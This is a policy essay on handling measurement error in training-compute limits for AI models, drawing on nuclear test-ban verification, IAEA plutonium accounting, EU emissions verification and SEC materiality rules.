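The assumption that the regulator has no other information is also too simple. OIML points out that the risks depend on how many items come close to the limit. Many training runs may well come close to a legal limit, because developers have a reason to plan for just under it. If a developer plans for 95 per cent of the limit and reliably stops there, the real chance of an excess is lower than in the table. If the developer makes several estimates and reports the lowest, the chance is higher. With two independent estimates, each with 15 per cent uncertainty, the lower one is typically about 8 per cent too low.

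Averaging the estimates helps, but the type of average can determine whether the figure exceeds the limit. Suppose the two methods give 8 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The ordinary average is 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the EU limit. The harmonic mean, which Erben and colleagues recommend, is 9.8 × 10^24, which is under it. But they tell developers to overestimate when chips run jobs in different number formats at once. They don't explain why they resolve doubt in the developer's favour in the first case and against the developer in the second.

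### Errors that a guard band won't catch

All these calculations assume that the developer has corrected every significant systematic error it knows about. A guard band for ordinary uncertainty won't cover a serious mistake that nobody has noticed.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes two such mistakes in Megatron-LM, a widely used library for training large models. The researchers compared the utilization that the training software reported with a second measure that didn't share its errors in counting operations. One job trained a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips. The software didn't account for the model compressing its data before passing it to the experts, so it reported 54 per cent utilization, while the second measure gave 26 per cent. Correcting the count lowered the reported figure to 18 per cent, so the original count was almost three times the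 correct one. The other mistake affected models that mix several types of layer, and in one case the software reported 25 per cent instead of 16.

If a developer believed its uncertainty was 15 per cent, a threefold error would be about seven standard deviations, which is practically impossible by the table. Both mistakes inflated the count, so developers would have reported too much. But an equally large undercount would make a model at nearly three times the limit appear to be under it. Many developers use the same software, so one bug could also push several companies' figures in the same direction. Regulators should ask for a check against a second measure before they rely on any stated uncertainty.

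### Who should bear the doubt

The consequences of crossing a limit vary a lot between regimes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. It separates "regulated" thresholds, above which a developer needs a licence or monitoring, from "strict" ones, which mark a prohibition. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal prohibits training above 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, training above the same threshold triggers a notification and safety duties.

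When crossing a limit triggers paperwork, an unnecessary notice takes some of the developer's staff time, but a missed one can leave the regulator unaware of a powerful model. It therefore makes sense for developers to give notice when in doubt. A developer whose uncertainty range extends past the limit could send a short message with its estimate and the uncertainty. More expensive duties, such as model evaluations and stronger security, could depend on the best estimate, provided that someone other than the developer checks that the uncertainty is within its cap.

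The main argument against a guard band is that regulators have limited staff. A guard band has much the same effect as a lower limit, and Erben and colleagues already think that the EU limit covers too many models. With 30 per cent uncertainty, guarded acceptance would extend coverage to models from 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Requiring a short notice for each of those additional models probably wouldn't add much work, but a full assessment would.

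Under a ban, developers should have to keep measured compute far enough below the limit to allow for error, because nobody can undo a training run that turns out to have been too large. Before penalizing a developer, however, a regulator should be confident that the developer broke the rule. One agreement can meet both requirements. If the ban is set at 10^24 FLOP and the uncertainty is 15 per cent, developers could train up to a measured 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The regulator would treat a run as a breach only above 1.28 × 10^24, or 1.59 × 10^24 if it wanted to be 99.9 per cent sure. Between the permitted level and the breach level, the developer would have to stop and hand over its records for a better measurement, much as a laboratory retests a suspect sample. The EU guidelines have no such intermediate range.

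Regulating runs above a lower threshold also makes a ban easier to enforce. In the three proposals that have both thresholds, the lower one is a hundredth of the ban threshold: 10^22 and 10^24 operations in MIRI's agreement, and 10^25 and 10^27 in the two that *How to Catch a GPU* lists under Miotti and Aguirre. By the time a run approaches the ban threshold, inspectors should have been monitoring it for almost all of its length, so they wouldn't have to rely on a single declared figure. Miotti's proposal also prohibits processing speeds above 10^19 operations per second. At that speed, a run would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, whatever its developer assumed about utilization.

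### Tolerance as headroom

The usual objection to a published tolerance is that developers will exploit it. The developer that reported 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP could have done so deliberately. Arms-control negotiators have faced similar concerns.

The EU clause requires a provider to believe that its figure is accurate to within 30 per cent, but doesn't require the figure to be its best estimate. A provider that knows the true count is over the Act's limit could choose a number near the bottom of that margin and truthfully say that it is close enough. The model would still be over the limit, but the provider could argue that it had followed the guidelines. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the provider's best estimate, using a method chosen before training starts, so that the tolerance excuses only mistakes.

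The headroom probably doesn't matter much for a notification limit. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, an extra 30 per cent is equivalent to about three months of progress in algorithms. Developers also have other ways to stay under a limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions, which needs no additional training compute.

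The objection is stronger for a prohibition. With simple acceptance and a 30 per cent tolerance, a ban at 10^24 FLOP is in practice a ban at 1.3 × 10^24 for any developer willing to use the margin. The regulator could lower the official limit to 7.7 × 10^23 to compensate, but that would penalize developers who measure accurately and report honestly.

Guarded acceptance handles this better, because a developer with a larger uncertainty has to declare a lower figure. But developers gain by understating their uncertainty. One that claims 5 per cent when the truth is 30 could declare 50 per cent more compute than its true uncertainty would allow. The regulator could avoid this by assigning an uncertainty to each measurement method, for example 5 per cent for a count from complete token logs and 15 per cent for chip-hours with measured utilization, and allowing a lower value only after an inspection.

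## How treaties and emissions rules handle measurement error

Governments have already written rules for uncertain figures in nuclear testing, nuclear fuel and carbon emissions. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came with an allowance for occasional small breaches. Nuclear inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain missing material, and the EU's emissions rules separate measurement uncertainty from reporting mistakes. Each approach has something useful for training compute, but would need to be adapted.

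### A test limit with an allowance for mistakes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). The country testing a weapon couldn't predict its yield exactly. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon expected to yield 145 kilotons that turns out to be more powerful. The other country had to estimate the yield from far away.

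The Soviet Union raised the prediction problem in 1974, and the two sides agreed on an answer, which the Federation of American Scientists' history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, reproduces in full. "One or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to check that it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

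This tolerance limits how often a country can be wrong but doesn't define how large a "slight" breach can be. A margin of, say, 10 per cent would have let both countries plan every test for 165 kilotons. Neither could plan to use the yearly allowance, since a planned breach isn't unintended. But the two sides could argue about whether 170 kilotons was slight, and neither could easily prove what the other had intended.

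A yearly allowance would be too generous for compute. Few developers train more than one or two models a year near a given limit, so the allowance could excuse every such model a developer trains. Developers also need it less than nuclear testers do, because a bomb releases its energy in an instant, while a developer can watch a run's total compute grow for weeks and stop it.

### Accusations based on a biased estimate

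During the 1980s, the United States estimated Soviet yields mainly from seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why these estimates could be too high. Seismologists converted the size of a wave into a yield using a relationship derived from explosions of known yield. That relationship fitted the American test site in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits waves strongly. The same explosion therefore produced larger seismic waves there, and without a correction the United States would consistently overestimate yields at that site.

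The yield estimates also had random error. Seismologists describe the overall uncertainty with a factor. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by this factor gives the lower and upper ends of a range that contains the true yield 95 times in 100.

| Method | Factor | Likely true yield if the estimate is 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic methods in official use in the 1980s | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Seismic methods with newer techniques | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
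| Seismic methods at a calibrated site, or measurement on site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

If the errors are log-normal, these factors correspond to standard uncertainties of about 35, 21 and 13 per cent, which is similar to the range for compute estimates.

In March 1987, the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. The evidence was weak. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above it. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, roughly half of the estimates will be too high, so even a country that obeys the limit should have a few estimates above it. Evernden and Marsh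 (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the incorrect claims of cheating on a failure to account for the geology.

Even if all ten had been real breaches, they would have averaged less than one a year. The agreed allowance could have covered them if they were slight, unintended and reasonably spread out.

The study also argues that a country can't use random error to cheat, because it can't predict which way the error will go. If a country tests at 200 kilotons and its rival's estimates have a factor of 2 uncertainty, one test has about a 21 per cent chance of appearing under the limit. The chance that five such tests all appear under it is about 1 in 2,600.

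This reassurance mostly doesn't apply to compute figures. Their largest errors are systematic, and the developer measures its own compute, so it may know whether its figure is too high or too low. It also trains too few large models for the errors to show up as a pattern.

### Measurement on site

The study mainly recommended calibrating the seismic estimates. The two countries could set off explosions of known yield at each test site, or measure some explosions independently, and use the results to correct the estimates. An inspector could do the same for compute by running a job with a known number of operations on the developer's cluster and comparing that number with the count from the developer's software.

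The Reagan administration preferred to measure every large nuclear test on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole beside the weapon. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Technicians used the rate at which the cable shortened to determine the shock wave's speed, and calculated the yield from that. The method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for large Soviet tests, but it required foreign staff and equipment at the test site each time. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could be about as accurate after calibration.

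A joint experiment in September 1988 supported that view. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for one Soviet explosion, very close to the on-site measurements.

The United States still wanted on-site measurement before ratifying the treaty. The two countries agreed on a new protocol in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it. According to FAS, the protocol provides for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and for on-site yield measurement above 50 kilotons, in addition to seismic monitoring.

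These thresholds are well below the limit, so even a poor forecast is good enough to decide which tests need measuring. A weapon planned for 50 kilotons would have to be three times as powerful as expected to reach the limit. An equivalent rule for the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would require independent measurement of any run planned for more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs planned below that level would be far enough from the EU threshold that the difference between 40 and 44 per cent utilization would not matter.

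### Plutonium that the accounts can't find

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Some plants handle plutonium as a powder or a liquid, which inspectors can't count item by item, so the operator keeps a running balance. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

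where PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. The part in brackets is what the plant should have, and PE is what the operator finds when it measures the stock.

At these plants, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because every term in the balance contains measurement error. The IAEA combines those errors into a standard error for the whole balance, called σMUF. It typically treats a MUF of more than two or three times σMUF as statistically significant.

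Suppose a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium. It takes in 7,500 and sends out 7,400, so it should have 600 left. The operator measures 540, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 60 kilograms. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1 per cent for this type of plant, which is 75 kilograms when applied to the year's intake. The MUF is 0.8 standard errors, so it is no evidence that anything is missing.

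But 60 kilograms of plutonium is well above the IAEA's *significant quantity* of 8 kilograms, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The plant could have lost seven times that amount without the test detecting anything unusual.

The smallest loss that the test will reliably detect is larger still. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or 123 kilograms. For a 95 per cent chance of setting off that alarm, a thief would have to take another 1.645 standard errors on top. The reliably detectable loss is therefore

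3.29 × 1 per cent × 7,500 kg ≈ 247 kg

or about 31 significant quantities. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites an almost identical estimate, 246 kilograms, for Japan's Rokkasho plant. With the same 1 per cent error, a plant that processed only 240 kilograms between stocktakes could just about detect the loss of one significant quantity.

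If the plant took stock monthly, it would process 625 kilograms between stocktakes, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 21 kilograms, assuming the error stayed at 1 per cent. A thief could still take a few kilograms a month without any single stocktake revealing it. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and looks for it by adding up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods, although systematic errors also build up in that total.

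A company's account of its chips has the same weakness, which gets worse as the company grows. If a company had a million H100s, 50 times as many as in the earlier example, an unexplained 1 per cent of a year's chip-hours could hide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of its chip-hours. The permitted gap in a company-wide account should therefore be a fixed number of operations, although a percentage tolerance makes sense for a single model's declared figure. Very large companies may not be able to meet a fixed limit from their records alone. The IAEA also supplements the balance with seals and surveillance systems.

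### Disputes that lasted for years

Lyman, a nuclear specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the IAEA's methods, describes several cases in which large discrepancies went unresolved for years. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms. The operator's system for measuring the stuck powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 of the 69 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if nearly all the powder was still in the plant.

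The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kilograms.

Another dispute concerned the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003, Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than it was supposed to have received since 1977, a gap of nearly 3 per cent. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to discarded fuel casings and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

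The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for items such as waste, nuclear losses and corrections to earlier figures, which an operator can adjust to produce whatever figure it wants for material unaccounted for (MUF) if nobody checks them. A compute account would have similar items, such as failed jobs, idle time and abandoned branches. A developer could label a million unexplained chip-hours "hardware failure", so inspectors should check these categories especially carefully.

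The accounts do sometimes reveal real losses. In 2005, they gave the first sign of a leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, where solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium had escaped from a pipe. Several safety instruments were faulty and had failed to detect it. However, the leak had gone on for about eight months before the accounts showed anything odd.

### Setting the expected error for each method

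The 1 per cent figure for reprocessing dates from the 1970s, and the IAEA has never revised it. The agency now publishes more detailed figures for individual measurements in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). Each value is the error that an ordinary plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve under normal conditions with a given method and material. Random and systematic errors have separate values. The targets aren't legal requirements, but inspectors can use them to judge whether an operator's measurements are unusually poor.

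The IAEA estimates measurement errors from the differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements of the same material, using a database that covers more than 30 years. Outside experts review the results. The estimates include errors from sources that nobody has identified, which an error budget can't include.

Nobody has a comparable set of measurements for compute. The 23-model comparison by Erben and colleagues used published information, and a developer's two calculations often share the same count of operations per token. A regulator could start collecting measurements by having inspectors independently count the operations in a sample of training runs. A few dozen pairs of developers' figures and inspectors' counts would provide a much better basis for a tolerance than the EU's 30 per cent, which applies to every method.

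### Emissions reports: uncertainty first, then mistakes

Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations, factories and airlines must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They usually calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, much as a developer calculates FLOP from tokens or chip-hours.

The rules first limit how uncertain the measurements may be. For the amount of an ordinary commercial fuel, Implementing Regulation 2018/2066 sets four tiers, which permit uncertainties of 7.5, 5, 2.5 and 1.5 per cent. Large emitters generally have to meet the stricter tiers. These percentages describe a range with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the EU's guidelines on training compute don't state a confidence level. The authority must also approve the company's monitoring plan.

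An independent verifier then checks the company's report for misstatements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, "not considering the uncertainty permissible" under the measurement rules. In the version consolidated on 1 January 2025, the materiality level is 5 per cent of total reported emissions for small and medium-sized installations, and 2 per cent for the largest. For airlines, it is 5 per cent for those emitting up to 500,000 tonnes a year, and 2 per cent for those emitting more.

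Suppose a medium-sized factory reports emissions of 400,000 tonnes, using fuel meters with a permitted uncertainty of 2.5 per cent. The true figure could be 10,000 tonnes higher because of meter error, and that wouldn't be a misstatement. If the factory also left out a backup boiler that emitted 12,000 tonnes, the omission would be a misstatement of 3 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent materiality level.

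A company must correct every misstatement that the verifier reports to it, even one below the materiality level. The verifier applies that level to errors that remain uncorrected when it writes its opinion. It has to add these together, so several small omissions can be material as a group. It can also treat an error below the level as material because of the error's nature or circumstances, or because the error could affect how the authority treats the report.

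The lower percentage for large emitters partly deals with the problem of the large plutonium plant. At 5 per cent, a factory that emits 400,000 tonnes can be off by 20,000 tonnes before it reaches the materiality level. A factory that emits 2 million tonnes could be off by 100,000 tonnes at the same percentage, but the 2 per cent level reduces this to 40,000.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) extended the system to two new kinds of report, on companies' climate-neutrality plans and on aviation's effects other than carbon dioxide. For each kind, the Commission set a single materiality level for all companies to keep the rules simple. It also repeated that verifiers shouldn't ignore errors just because they fall below that level.

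The percentages don't transfer well to compute. A factory that understates its emissions by 3 per cent avoids paying for 3 per cent of its allowances, and the harm grows steadily with the error. With a compute limit, a similarly small error can hide a breach of the limit, as when the officer in the earlier case certified 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the true count was 10.1 × 10^24. If the cause was a forgotten batch of rollouts, a 5 per cent materiality level would allow the omission. The clause about how the authority treats the report would cover it, so a compute rule that adopted the percentage would need the clause too.

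The two-stage structure is more useful because it treats imprecise measurements and omissions separately. A regulator could permit 5 per cent uncertainty for a count from token logs and still require the developer to correct a forgotten training stage that amounted to 1 per cent. The EU's 30 per cent margin for compute doesn't make this distinction, so a developer could argue that it covers both.

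Two other emissions rules would be worth copying. When a company has lost data and has no approved way to fill the gap, the verifier checks that its substitute doesn't underestimate emissions. A developer that lost a week of logs could assume that the chips ran at full speed throughout. The other rule applies when one site pipes carbon dioxide to another and both measure it. If their measurements differ by no more than the uncertainty of their instruments, both sites report the average. Otherwise, they have to make a cautious adjustment that the authority approves. A developer and its cloud company could reconcile their chip-hour counts the same way.

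### Remeasurement, accumulation and records

| Quantity | Can anyone measure it again? | Do errors accumulate? | Who holds the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of a nuclear test | No, but analysts can re-examine seismic recordings | No, each test has its own yield | Both countries |
| Plutonium in a plant | Yes, if it is still there | Yes, from one balance to the next | The operator, with separate measurements by inspectors |
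| Carbon dioxide from a factory | No, but fuel invoices and stocks remain | Yes, over the reporting year | The operator, with some evidence from fuel suppliers |
| Training compute | Only from logs, or by repeating some of the work | Yes, over the run and across the company's chips | The developer, and sometimes a cloud company |

Compute is harder to check after the fact than plutonium because computing operations leave no material to weigh. The Tokai operator could settle its dispute by opening the equipment, even years later, but a developer that never logged its discarded rollouts has no comparable way to establish how much compute they used.

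Outsiders have less independent evidence of training compute than of nuclear explosions. The United States could record Soviet explosions without Soviet permission, and seismologists could return to the recordings when their methods improved. Power use is the nearest equivalent for a data centre, but it gives a much less reliable estimate of the number of operations performed. A compute rule therefore has to specify before training starts which records the developer will keep and who will hold a copy. Nuclear plants have to record their instrument calibrations and their estimates of random and systematic error, and developers could do the same for utilization.

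Compute does have one advantage, which is that an inspector can repeat part of the work. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D the number that the operator has falsified, and β the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Suppose a developer divides its training log into 1,000 segments and has falsified 50. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment, the inspector has to re-run 59, or about 6 per cent of the training. If the developer divides the same log into 100,000 segments and has again falsified 5 per cent, the inspector needs only 60, which is 0.06 per cent of the training. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, and it works only for segments that are in the log. To find work that the developer left out altogether, the inspector would still need the account of chip-hours.

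## Which errors matter: the materiality test from financial reporting

An inspector who re-runs part of a developer's training, or compares its logs with its cloud bills, will probably find some errors. Correcting all of them may not be worth the time, so a compute rule needs a test for which ones matter. Accountants use such a test, called materiality. US courts and regulators have refined it for half a century, mostly to protect investors, and researchers have studied how companies apply it to their own mistakes.

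### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The usual legal test comes from a dispute over a 1969 takeover. National Industries bought 34 per cent of TSC Industries and put five of its nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then agreed to sell TSC's assets to National and asked the shareholders to approve. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the document sent to shareholders left out several facts, such as that National's president chaired TSC's board.

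The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) held that a fact left out of such a document is material if a reasonable shareholder very probably *would* have given it weight when voting. This was a higher bar than the appeals court had used when it sided with Northway, which was that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider the fact important. Under the Supreme Court's test, the fact doesn't have to be capable of changing the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information. The justices worried that under the lower standard, managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". They also thought courts should resolve doubts in the shareholders' favour, partly because managers control what goes into the proxy statement.

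Northway didn't win outright, because an omission is judged against the total mix of information. The document had already disclosed the 34 per cent stake and the five directors, so the chairmanship might not have added much. Similarly, if an officer declares 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with a range that extends past the EU limit, a later correction to 10.1 × 10^24 adds less than it would if the officer had given no range.

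In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to securities fraud. The company Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that talks become material only once the two sides agree on a price and structure. The Court rejected this fixed line and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its importance.

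The same reasoning is useful for uncertain compute figures. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with a standard uncertainty of 15 per cent. There is a 24 per cent chance that the model is over the EU limit. The developer then finds that it left out 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which raises the figure to 9.5 × 10^24 and the chance to 37 per cent. The best estimate is still under the limit, but a regulator deciding which models to inspect would probably want to know about the error, especially if models over the limit were banned.

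### Five per cent is only a first step

By the 1990s, many companies and auditors were treating errors below 5 per cent as immaterial except in outrageous cases, such as executives stealing from the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the disclosure laws, objected to this practice. Its *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4 per cent. Because no single item is off by more than 5 per cent, the managers and the auditor decide that the accounts need no correction.

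The SEC's staff reject that reasoning. A company may use 5 per cent as a first step, but it must then consider the circumstances, because a fixed percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's views and isn't a formal SEC rule. Ho (2024) reports in *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* that a former SEC official asked many people whether the bulletin's list of factors had gaps after 25 years, and heard no suggestions.

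The list has nine factors that can make a small error material. Most of them have some equivalent for compute:

| Factor in Bulletin 99 | Equivalent for training compute |
|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely, or is an estimate | Chip-hours and token counts, or utilization |
| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | It hides how fast a developer's training runs are growing |
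| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | None |
| It turns a loss into income, or the reverse | It moves a model across a compute limit |
| It concerns an important part of the business | It concerns a stage that the rules single out, such as post-training in MIRI's agreement |
| It affects compliance with regulations | It hides a breach of a licence or a state-imposed cap |
| It affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts | Little, unless a contract limits compute use |
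| It increases managers' pay | It earns someone a bonus for releasing a model on time |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | It conceals a prohibited training run |

The factor about errors that turn a loss into income is the closest match to a compute limit. If a company with $1 billion in sales loses $1 million but reports a profit of $1 million, the error is only 0.2 per cent of sales, but it makes an unprofitable company look profitable. The case for treating an error as material is even stronger when it puts a compute figure on the wrong side of a legal limit, because the developer's legal duties change as soon as the model passes the limit, whereas investors can decide for themselves how much a small loss matters.

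An error can be material even when no limit is involved. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned companies against using the absence of the nine factors to excuse a large error. Suppose a developer declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 6 × 10^24. Both figures are under the EU limit, but the regulator would want to know how the developer missed half of the compute and whether its other figures have the same problem.

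### Precise records and rough estimates

Bulletin 99 tolerates larger errors in items that are harder to measure. It quotes an accounting standard that compares a company's unpaid bills with the possible cost of lawsuits against it. The company can add up its bills almost exactly but can only guess what a court will award, so an error that would be material in the total for unpaid bills may be trivial in the estimate for lawsuits.

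A 3 per cent error in chip-hours is a bad sign because the developer could have checked an invoice, but an error of the same size in utilization is unremarkable.

The accounting standard refers to *attainable* precision, which may be much better than what the company achieved. A developer with complete token logs might know its compute to within about 3 per cent, while one that kept no logs might know it only to within 15 per cent. If the allowance grew with each developer's actual uncertainty, the second developer could excuse much larger errors because its records were worse. The regulator should base the allowance on what a competent developer could have measured.

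This factor is better for judging the developer than for judging how much the correct figure matters. A developer that assumed 40 per cent utilization when the chips ran at 44 may have made a reasonable estimate, but the regulator still needs to know about the correction if it puts the model over the compute level at which a ban applies.

### Errors made on purpose

Suppose a rule has a 5 per cent tolerance, and a developer declares 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when it knows the true count is 1.04 × 10^25. The declared figure is 4.8 per cent too low. A purely numerical test would not distinguish this from an honest error of the same size.

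The SEC staff consider deliberate errors just under a percentage threshold significant for two reasons. First, managers who shift a number on purpose presumably think the difference will matter to readers. Their intent doesn't make the error material by itself, but it is evidence of materiality. Second, if managers routinely use up the permitted error, every figure they publish has what the bulletin calls a "management-directed margin of misstatement". A regulator that caught a developer doing this would have to assume that the developer's earlier figures were also about 5 per cent too low.

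US law has a separate rule for records. Listed companies must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and "in reasonable detail", meaning the level of detail that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. A false entry can therefore be illegal even if it is immaterial to investors. To judge whether a company acted reasonably, SEC staff consider how significant the error is, how it arose, how much it would cost to fix, and how clear the accounting rules were.

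A similar rule would work well for compute logs. If a crash erased 0.1 per cent of the rollout records, the developer shouldn't have to reconstruct them at great expense. But if an engineer relabelled the same rollouts as "hardware failure" to lower the total, the developer would have broken the rule, however few there were. The clarity of the rules would also matter. California's law doesn't mention recomputed activations, so a developer that left them out and disclosed this could reasonably defend the choice.

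### Small errors that add up

Errors that are immaterial each year can add up to a serious problem. In the main example in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), a company overstates a debt by $20 a year for five years, which leaves the debt on its balance sheet $100 too high.

Companies had been measuring such errors in two ways. The *rollover* method counts only the part that arose in the current year, which is $20. A company using it can ignore the error every year until the total is so large that correcting it would distort that year's income. Some companies then proposed to leave the false amount on the balance sheet forever.

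The *iron curtain* method counts the whole $100 error in the current balance sheet. If the company removes the full $100 in the fifth year, its balance sheet is right, but only $20 of the correction belongs to that year. The other $80 makes the year's expenses too low, and the method doesn't count this as an error.

Under the bulletin, companies must measure the error both ways and correct it if either result is material. If correcting the whole error in the current year would materially distort that year's income, the company must revise the earlier years' figures instead.

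Training compute can accumulate errors in the same way. A model's running total resembles the balance sheet, and the compute added in each quarter resembles the income statement. Suppose a developer correctly declares 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model and then updates the model every quarter for a year. Each update takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the software doesn't log the rollouts, which account for half of that compute. The counting rule adds every update to the model's total.

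| Quarter | Declared total (10^24 FLOP) | True total | Omitted this quarter | Omitted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 (3.5%) | 0.3 (3.5%) |
| 2 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 0.3 (3.3%) | 0.6 (6.5%) |
| 3 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 0.3 (3.1%) | 0.9 (9.2%) |
| 4 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 0.3 (2.9%) | 1.2 (11.5%) |

The percentages are shares of the true total. With the rollover method, the error stays under 5 per cent and appears to shrink. If the developer corrected only the fourth quarter's omission, it would declare 9.5 × 10^24 and still appear to be under the EU limit. With the iron curtain method, the error passes 5 per cent in the second quarter, two quarters before the model crosses the limit.

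Now suppose the developer discovers the mistake in a fifth quarter, after another update of the same size. It logs this update correctly and adds all the missing compute to that quarter's report. The running total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is correct, but the report shows 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of new training when the actual amount was only 6 × 10^23. The model also appears to have crossed the limit a quarter later than it did, which matters under the EU Act because a provider has only two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer should correct each quarter's report separately.

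A running list of known errors would have exposed this problem early. US auditors keep such a list and leave off only errors that are "clearly trivial". *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors' treatment of misstatements* (Jha, 2026) describes new staff guidance on the practice from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. A "clearly trivial" error is much smaller than one that is merely "not material", and the auditor has to consider an error's nature and circumstances as well as its size.

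A compute rule could let developers ignore isolated errors below, say, 1 per cent of the limit, record larger ones on a list, and correct the figure when the listed errors together become material. Each omission in the example is 3 per cent of the EU limit, so the first would have gone on the list as soon as someone noticed it. Developers should add together smaller errors with the same cause before deciding whether to ignore them, because otherwise a small omission repeated every day would never be listed.

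Errors that cancel out in a total can still make accounts misleading. Bulletin 99 gives the example of a company that overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, which leaves its profit correct. The bulletin also advises particular care when a company offsets an error in an estimate against an error in something it can measure exactly. A developer that forgot to count 4 × 10^23 FLOP of logged rollouts shouldn't be able to leave them out by arguing that its utilization estimate was probably too high by a similar amount.

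### How companies judge their own errors

Managers usually make the first decision about whether an error is material, subject to their auditor's approval. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examines how managers defend these decisions. It starts with 2,748 errors that US companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015 and corrected as immaterial. The SEC had written to ask for the reasoning in 116 cases. Eight of the replies were confidential, leaving 108 cases.

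Many of the errors were large. In half of the 76 replies that compared the error with earnings, the error was at least 23.7 per cent of earnings in at least one period. In three-quarters of them, it was at least 7.9 per cent. Some of these percentages overstate the seriousness of the error, because even a small error can be a large share of earnings at a company that barely broke even. But in a subset that the researchers checked, unusually low earnings accounted for only about half of the periods above 5 per cent.

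Companies often argued that earnings or cash flow had been abnormally low in the period concerned. The researchers found 17 to 26 per cent of these claims doubtful, depending on the test. The SEC didn't challenge any of them.

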